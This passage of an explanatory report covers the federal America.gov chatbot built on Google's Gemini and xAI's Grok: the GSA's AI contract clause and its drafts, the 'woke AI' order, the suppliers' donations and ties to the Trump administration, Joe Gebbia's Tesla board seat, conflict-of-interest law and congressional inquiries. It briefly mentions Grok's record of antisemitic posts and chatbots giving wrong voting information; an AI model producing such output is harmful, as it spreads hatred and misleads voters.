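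These reports go to the government, so the clause alone would not make the GSA tell users which models write the answers on America.gov.

### The unbiased-AI rule

The clause also implements Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", for which OMB issued guidance in December 2025. The GSA's June draft referred to "unbiased AI principles" and prohibited suppliers from building "partisan or ideological judgments" into their models.

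Suppliers objected that they could not guarantee this, because a model's answers vary, people disagree about what is neutral, and a reseller does not control how a model is trained. The GSA removed most mentions of the principles from the final version. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

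Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The government can still ask for documents about the unbiased AI principles and test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. McSherry worried that officials could label particular content ideological and refuse to work with a supplier because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thought the new wording reduced officials' room to put political pressure on suppliers but did not eliminate it.

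A supplier could defend the chatbot's first answers about the 2020 election under the clause's wording about accuracy. An official who disliked them might call them "unsolicited ideological content", although users had asked about the election.

The chatbot's later refusals most likely came from the operator's settings, while the clause places its duties on the supplier. Suppliers must give guidance when compliance depends on how a model is set up, but the clause would not stop the GSA from blocking a subject.

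### How the clause changed between March and September

The first draft, from March, was much tougher on suppliers. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) warned that they would have to give the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use of their systems. The Pentagon had demanded similar freedom from Anthropic weeks earlier. The draft also required contractors to use only "American AI Systems" and, within 30 days of winning a contract, to disclose every AI system used for the work.

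In June the GSA (2026) asked for comments on a revised draft of its AI contract clause. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents federal contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower licence and risk-based screening of foreign ownership. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed other concessions, such as protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract.

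| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Only American systems allowed | Screening of foreign ownership according to risk | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules on to fully open models or open-source components |
| Bias | Must follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Principles remain, with a ban on embedded ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
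| Suspension | Allowed if a system fails the principles | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing a model | Government may seek the costs | Capped | At most 25% of the order's value, after termination for cause |

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline, and many were still critical. The most hostile response reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) came from the data analysis company Palantir, which asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to make one for the whole government. Palantir also objected to being held responsible for other companies' models, which it could not control.

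Nvidia, the chipmaker, was more concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their publishers may never see government data or have any contact with the government. Nvidia argued that the draft would in practice exclude these publishers because they could not carry out the duties it imposed.

The GSA accepted part of this argument. Subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. Models whose code, training data and weights are all public are exempt from some of the foreign-control rules, but models with only public weights are not. The exemption matters little for America.gov because Google and xAI are American companies and Gemini is a closed model. The terms on data, changes and bias matter more for both companies.

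### Whether the clause binds America.gov's suppliers

The government must have obtained the models before the site opened, so any contract for them was probably signed before the clause was final. The clause does not automatically change such a contract, but according to Will, contracting officers may add it at their discretion.

The March draft would have left less to discretion. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explained that the GSA intended to put the clause into every new and existing schedule contract. The GSA planned to add the final version in a routine schedule update on 6 November. It normally asks companies that already hold schedule contracts to sign such updates. Later orders would then include the new terms, but an order already placed for America.gov might keep the old ones unless someone amended it.

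The clause is part of the GSA's own regulations, so it might not cover a contract that the National Design Studio signed separately. If the GSA bought the models through a reseller's schedule contract, the reseller would have to pass the clause's duties on to Google or xAI.

The order against "woke AI" applies more widely than the new clause. It requires agencies to include unbiased-AI terms in contracts signed after OMB's guidance and to add them to older contracts where practicable. A contract that the GSA signed for America.gov in 2026 should therefore contain some terms on bias, even without the new clause.

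### Google's new product and the November extension

Gemini for government services, which Google introduced at its October summit, is in preview for federal, state and local agencies. According to Will, it includes skills for government staff, connections to systems they often use, and agents made by other companies. Google lists tasks such as interpreting policy, handling incoming documents, rewriting official text in plain language and answering the public.

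The public does not see most of this work. An agency could use the product to process the forms that America.gov will one day collect, even if a different model runs the chatbot that applicants use. Google's role in a passport or benefit application could therefore grow without any change to the chatbot. Google said that the product "will meet" the highest security standards, which suggests that the product had not yet completed every review.

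At the summit, Dahut said Google was supporting "the administration's vision for digital modernization". Forst, the GSA's administrator, called America.gov his "moonshot" and said people would do more with the government "if we get it right". He promised bigger steps in the coming year but would not reveal the next one. Neither he nor Dahut is quoted on what Google earns from the site.

Google's OneGov offer expired on 15 November. Two days later, the GSA updated its website to show that the offer would continue until 28 February 2027. Will reported that the price stayed at $0.47 per agency and that the cloud discount continued. This was the second short extension in about two months. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to usage discounts. Google and the GSA may still be negotiating a similar deal, though neither has said so.

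Usage-based terms would suit a public chatbot better than a price per agency, and would make its cost more visible because each question would add to the bill. The timing could be awkward for America.gov, because Google's offer is due to end in February and xAI's in March, just as the site is supposed to start taking forms and applications. A completed application will probably use far more tokens than a question about office hours.

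OMB's instructions to agencies on connecting their services to America.gov are due by 28 December. They might not mention the models. But the chatbot will receive more questions as agencies connect more services, and somebody will have to pay for the answers. The GSA has charged other agencies for Login.gov, and it could try to share the cost of America.gov in the same way.

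## The two companies' ties to the administration

No contract or written justification for using Gemini and Grok on America.gov has become public. Before the launch, Google and Musk had both given money to Trump or his causes. Gebbia, who oversaw the site, is a director of Tesla, Musk's car company.

### Money for Trump and his causes

Most of the figures below come from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. The terms of YouTube's settlement are in a court filing, and The Wall Street Journal reported the amount X paid.

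| Date | Who paid | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Musk | About $290 million | Electing Trump and other Republicans | FEC filings |
| January 2025 | Google | $1 million | Trump's inauguration | FEC filing |
| February 2025 | X | About $10 million | Settling a lawsuit by Trump | The Wall Street Journal |
| June 2025 | Musk | $15 million | Three Republican political groups, including Trump's MAGA Inc. | FEC filings |
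| September 2025 | YouTube, owned by Google | $24.5 million | Settling a lawsuit by Trump | Court filing |

Musk was the largest known donor in the 2024 election. Most of his donations went to America PAC, a group he founded to support Trump. SpaceX could not legally have made these donations because it is a federal contractor, and contractors may not give to candidates, parties or political action committees. A contractor's owner may give personally, and contractors themselves may donate to an inauguration.

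Both lawsuits date from 2021, when Trump sued Twitter, Facebook and YouTube for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol. Musk later bought Twitter and renamed it X. X merged with xAI in March 2025, according to the biography of Musk that Tesla published for its 2026 shareholder meeting. X, which paid Trump $10 million, therefore now has the same owner as Grok.

About 90% of YouTube's $24.5 million settlement ($22 million) went on Trump's behalf to the Trust for the National Mall, a charity collecting money for his new White House ballroom. The rest went to other plaintiffs. YouTube settled on 29 September 2025, one year before America.gov opened, and did not admit wrongdoing.

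A month later, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Senate Democrats Probe “Pay-to-Play Corruption” Behind Trump’s Privately Funded White House Ballroom* (2025) named Google among the funders of the $300 million project, along with Meta, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. It did not name Musk or his companies. About $200 million had come in by then, but the senators could link only $60 million to particular donors. If that $60 million includes the $22 million YouTube settlement, more than a third of it came from Google. Google paid the settlement to end a lawsuit, however, and it is unclear whether the company also made a separate donation.

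Some competitors of Google and xAI also gave money. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, each gave $1 million to the inauguration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025, according to FEC filings. That is more than Trump's causes would have received from Google's inauguration gift and settlement combined, yet Gebbia did not name OpenAI as a supplier of America.gov.

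### Musk's government job and his quarrel with Trump

Musk worked for the government from Trump's inauguration until 30 May 2025. He was the public face of DOGE, although the White House told a court that he was only an adviser to the president and had no formal authority over DOGE. In May, Reuters reported that DOGE staff were using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product.

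Musk and Trump fell out publicly on 5 June 2025 over Trump's tax and spending bill. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk claimed Trump would have lost the election without him. A month later Musk announced plans for a new political party.

The quarrel doesn't seem to have stopped xAI's federal business. The GSA apparently approved xAI's service terms on 26 June, and the Pentagon award followed on 14 July. Musk also kept some ties, donating $15 million to Republican groups three weeks after the quarrel began.

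Trump and Musk shook hands in public on 21 September 2025, at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk. The GSA announced the Grok deal four days later, and Musk's statement, quoted by Axios, began "Thanks to President Trump and his administration". The White House had reportedly intervened on Grok's behalf before the two men publicly reconciled. In an August email, a GSA official wrote that the White House wanted Grok back on the schedule.

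The following September, Musk was a special guest at the event where Trump launched America.gov. The invitation also listed Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Tom Brown of Anthropic and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to *特朗普将在白宫宴请AI巨头* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Red Star News. The event covered energy and space as well as AI, so Musk may have been invited as much for his rocket business as for Grok. His only other known part in the launch was his repost that afternoon.

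### Gebbia's seat on Tesla's board

Gebbia used to support Democrats. He put over $200,000 towards Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and a similar sum towards Joe Biden's in 2020, according to *He Co-Founded Airbnb. Now He's a Red-Pilled Billionaire Helping Trump* (Lorenz, 2026). The article, which is very critical of his politics, calls Musk his "pal".

Gebbia joined Tesla's board in 2022 and DOGE in February 2025. At DOGE he worked on moving federal employees' retirement applications from paper to the internet. In April 2025, while doing that work, he bought about $1 million of Tesla shares, according to a securities filing. Trump made him chief design officer four months later.

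Gebbia almost certainly still has his seat on Tesla's board. He won a new three-year term in 2025, and Tesla listed him among its directors for the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. His biography in that listing gives both his government post and his place on the audit committee. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reported that only Musk, board chair Robyn Denholm and JB Straubel were up for election at that meeting.

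Tesla has a financial interest in xAI, the company that makes Grok. In January 2026 it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI the next month would have turned that stake into SpaceX shares. Ira Ehrenpreis, another Tesla director, joined SpaceX's board in February, according to Lambert. Gebbia's audit committee normally reviews transactions between Tesla and Musk's other companies.

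Tesla and SpaceX may also merge. Musk said on 20 October that both boards had formed special committees to look into it (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). If they merged while Gebbia kept both jobs, he would be a director of the company that owns Grok, or would at least have helped to sell Tesla to it.

### Google's court cases and its link to SpaceX

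Google has had a strong reason to want good relations with the administration, because the Justice Department has been suing it since 2020. The first case, filed under Trump, concerned internet search, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. The second, filed under Biden in 2023, concerned the technology for selling online ads, and Google lost it in April 2025.

In the search case, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. On 2 September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale and imposed milder remedies, such as requiring Google to share some search data with competitors. Two days later, Trump congratulated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at a White House dinner, and Pichai thanked the administration for its constructive dialogue.

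The department's conduct in the case mostly suggests there was no deal, though a critic could read that exchange as a sign of one. The department asked for the sale of Chrome after Google donated to the inauguration, and in February 2026 it appealed the judge's decision. It made one concession in March 2025, when it dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

Google also has a link to xAI through SpaceX. It invested in SpaceX in 2015, and Donald Harrison, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined SpaceX's board that year. Harrison left in 2026 without any disagreement with the company, according to the Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years*. Google and xAI compete for federal AI work, but Google would have profited slightly from xAI's success while it held SpaceX shares.

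### Lunch with the AI executives

A few hours after the America.gov event began, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were due to host a lunch on AI at the White House. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 people who had accepted. Musk and Pichai were among them, as were the chief executives of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Brockman of OpenAI. Neither Gebbia nor Forst, the head of the GSA, was on the list.

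The lunch was about how far the government should regulate AI, and it cannot have affected the choice of models because America.gov was already running. The guest list shows that the site's suppliers were not the only companies with access to the president. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had dined privately with Trump two days earlier, despite the February ban on Anthropic's products.

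### What conflict-of-interest law covers

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter, such as a contract award, that affects their own financial interests. The employee's own interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, or any organisation where the employee is a director. Prosecutors do not have to prove a bribe. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

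The statute does not cover the president or vice president, so it would not apply to Trump even if he had chosen a supplier that had paid for his ballroom.

The statute did not apply to Musk in September 2026 because he was not a government employee. It had applied in early 2025, when he was a special government employee, someone appointed to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Such employees can keep outside jobs and income that a full-time official might have to give up. In February 2025 the White House press secretary said Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to judge his own conflicts. He could have broken the law if he took part in DOGE's decision to use Grok, but Reuters did not establish that he had.

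Gebbia's position raises a more serious legal question because he worked for the government while the studio was building America.gov. Tesla's financial interests, probably including its SpaceX shares, count as his under the statute.

Tesla's $2 billion stake was about 0.16% of the combined company when SpaceX and xAI merged at a value of $1.25 trillion. If the government paid $2.5 million a year for Grok's answers, Tesla's share of that revenue would be about $4,000. But the size of a gain or loss doesn't matter under federal ethics regulations, and the usual exemption for small shareholdings covers only shares that belong to the employee or close family.

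Whether Gebbia broke the statute would depend on what he did. He led the team that built the site and told reporters which models it used, but a GSA official may have selected or bought Grok. Supervising that official's work on the purchase could still count as taking part in it.

Gebbia may also have recused himself from the decision or received a waiver. The official who appoints an employee can grant a written waiver after deciding that the employee's financial interest is too small to affect their work, and the government must give the public a copy on request. No waiver or recusal has surfaced, and Tesla's biography of him mentions neither. Recusals often leave no public record, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that he took part.

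It is also unclear whether Gebbia is a special government employee. Senior political appointees who work full time generally may not accept pay for sitting on a company's board, so he probably either is a special government employee or serves on Tesla's board without pay.

Under a broader ethics regulation, employees should not work on a matter without permission if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, for example because of a business relationship with one of the parties. Gebbia helps oversee Musk at Tesla, and Musk runs the company that supplies Grok, so asking for permission would have been prudent even if Tesla had owned no SpaceX shares. Breaking this regulation can lead to discipline but is not a crime.

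No official involved in America.gov is known to hold a job or board seat at Google. Bribery law would apply to the company's settlement and inauguration gift only if Google had paid in exchange for an official act, and there is no evidence that it did. Such payments are otherwise legal, even when the payer hopes for goodwill.

### Conflicts within the contractors

Federal purchasing rules also deal with conflicts inside the companies that sell to the government. A contracting officer has to avoid three situations, or reduce the risk from them:

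- a company helps to write the requirements for a contract that it then tries to win;
- a company has confidential information about its competitors;
- a company has to judge its own products or a competitor's.

xAI's most likely problem is access to confidential information. DOGE had access to records at many agencies, and xAI would have had an unfair advantage if DOGE staff had given it competitors' prices, though no one has reported that they did. If one of America.gov's models checks the other's drafts, one company's product would be evaluating a competitor's. This is probably a minor problem, because the GSA sets the instructions and can test the results itself.

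Contracting officers also may not knowingly buy from a company that a government employee owns or controls, unless there is a compelling reason. For special government employees, the rule usually applies only if they could influence the award or the contract grew out of their government work. Musk left the government about six weeks before xAI's Pentagon award and more than a year before America.gov opened, so this rule wouldn't have prevented either purchase.

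### Favour or ordinary business

Critics see a pattern of companies paying for influence. The senators who wrote to Trump about the ballroom argued that private donations let wealthy interests "buy access to the President". Public Citizen calculated in November 2025 that the ballroom's corporate donors had received $279 billion in government contracts over the previous five years, and that three large lobbying firms represented two-thirds of those donors.

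The $279 billion in contracts fits both readings. The donors have that much business to lose if the president turns against them. But Biden was president for most of those five years, so the donations cannot explain most of the contracts, and a company with that much federal business will often deal with any White House.

The administration's defenders can also point out that agencies across the government already used Gemini and Grok, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had similar deals. This is a good defence of choosing Google, because its cloud services had the strictest FedRAMP authorisation and Gemini had been the Pentagon's main chatbot for months. An official with no interest in the ballroom could easily have picked it.

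The defence is weaker for xAI. Approval made Grok eligible, but it does not explain why the site's builders preferred it to ChatGPT, which was also approved and had no comparable record of antisemitic posts. They may have chosen Grok for its price or speed, as Grok 4 Fast was cheap, or because they wanted a second supplier. Gebbia's link to Musk could also explain the choice. He may have known xAI's people and products better, which would be a form of favour even if he didn't see it that way.

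No source shows that a donation, a settlement or a friendship affected the choice of models for America.gov. The closest evidence is the GSA email about restoring Grok "per the WH", but it concerned whether agencies could buy Grok at all, and an official wrote it about 13 months before the site opened. The email makes a similar request for America.gov more plausible but does not show that anyone made one.

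### Himes's letter and the other inquiries

On 28 September 2026, the day before the launch, Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut warned some ballroom donors that Congress might investigate them. Himes is the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Political Wire's *Top House Democrat Vows Probe of Intel Contractors* (2026), quoting The Wall Street Journal, described him as the expected chair if Republicans lost the House.

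Himes wrote to the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for hundreds of companies that work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. He warned about members that had helped to fund the ballroom and reportedly have significant intelligence contracts (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026). The committee might ask how the administration sought the contributions, and whether the companies gave in order to win contracts or gain access to officials.

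The press release does not name any company or mention America.gov. The warning would apply to Google only if it belongs to the association and has such intelligence contracts. SpaceX was not on the senators' list of ballroom funders, so the warning probably was not aimed at it. America.gov is also an odd subject for this committee, because Trump's order excludes the intelligence agencies from the site.

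Senate Democrats had begun asking about the ballroom a year earlier. In October 2025, Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Gary Peters, the senior Democrats on three committees, wrote to Trump to ask who was paying and what the donors had been promised. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the project's builders and designers that month and to donors on 3 November, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In December, Blumenthal (2025), in *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Trump Ballroom Donors*, asked people and companies invited to a donor dinner on 15 October to preserve their records, including any about what Trump's representatives may have agreed to give in return.

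In November 2026 a U.S. attorney, one of the Justice Department's regional prosecutors, warned Blumenthal about that inquiry, and Blumenthal replied that he would not be intimidated (Hagen, 2026, *Amid clash with U.S. attorney, Blumenthal says he won't be 'bullied'*).

Himes and three other Democrats also wrote to the heads of Alphabet, SpaceX and more than 20 other technology companies in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. They complained that some of the companies' chatbots made too many mistakes about how to vote, and urged the companies to use official sources and give links in each answer, both of which America.gov already does. The letter was about the companies' own products, but the concern applies equally to a government site that tells people how to register to vote.

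Congress does not appear to have opened an inquiry into America.gov's suppliers. Senator Warren's questions in September 2025 were about xAI's Pentagon contract, and Senator Rosen's were about Grok's approval for agencies in general.

### What Congress can do from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Until then they are in the minority, so the administration and the companies can ignore most of their letters. Once in control, Democrats will chair the committees. Chairs can call hearings and, under their committees' rules, issue legally binding subpoenas for documents or testimony.

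Himes's committee could look at Grok's use on classified networks, but other committees are better placed to investigate America.gov. The House Oversight Committee and the Senate Homeland Security Committee deal with federal purchasing and ethics. Whitehouse's committee has authority over the GSA.

A committee could ask the GSA for the order that pays for each model, the reasons for choosing it and the results of any safety tests. It could also ask whether Gebbia had a waiver and request his messages with Musk or xAI about the site. Congress could have the GAO audit the purchase or use a spending bill to require the GSA to name its AI suppliers, although Trump could veto the bill.

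The White House may refuse to hand over internal discussions by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. A court fight over that claim can last for years. Google, SpaceX and any reseller cannot claim the privilege themselves, so a committee might get the contracts sooner by subpoenaing the companies.
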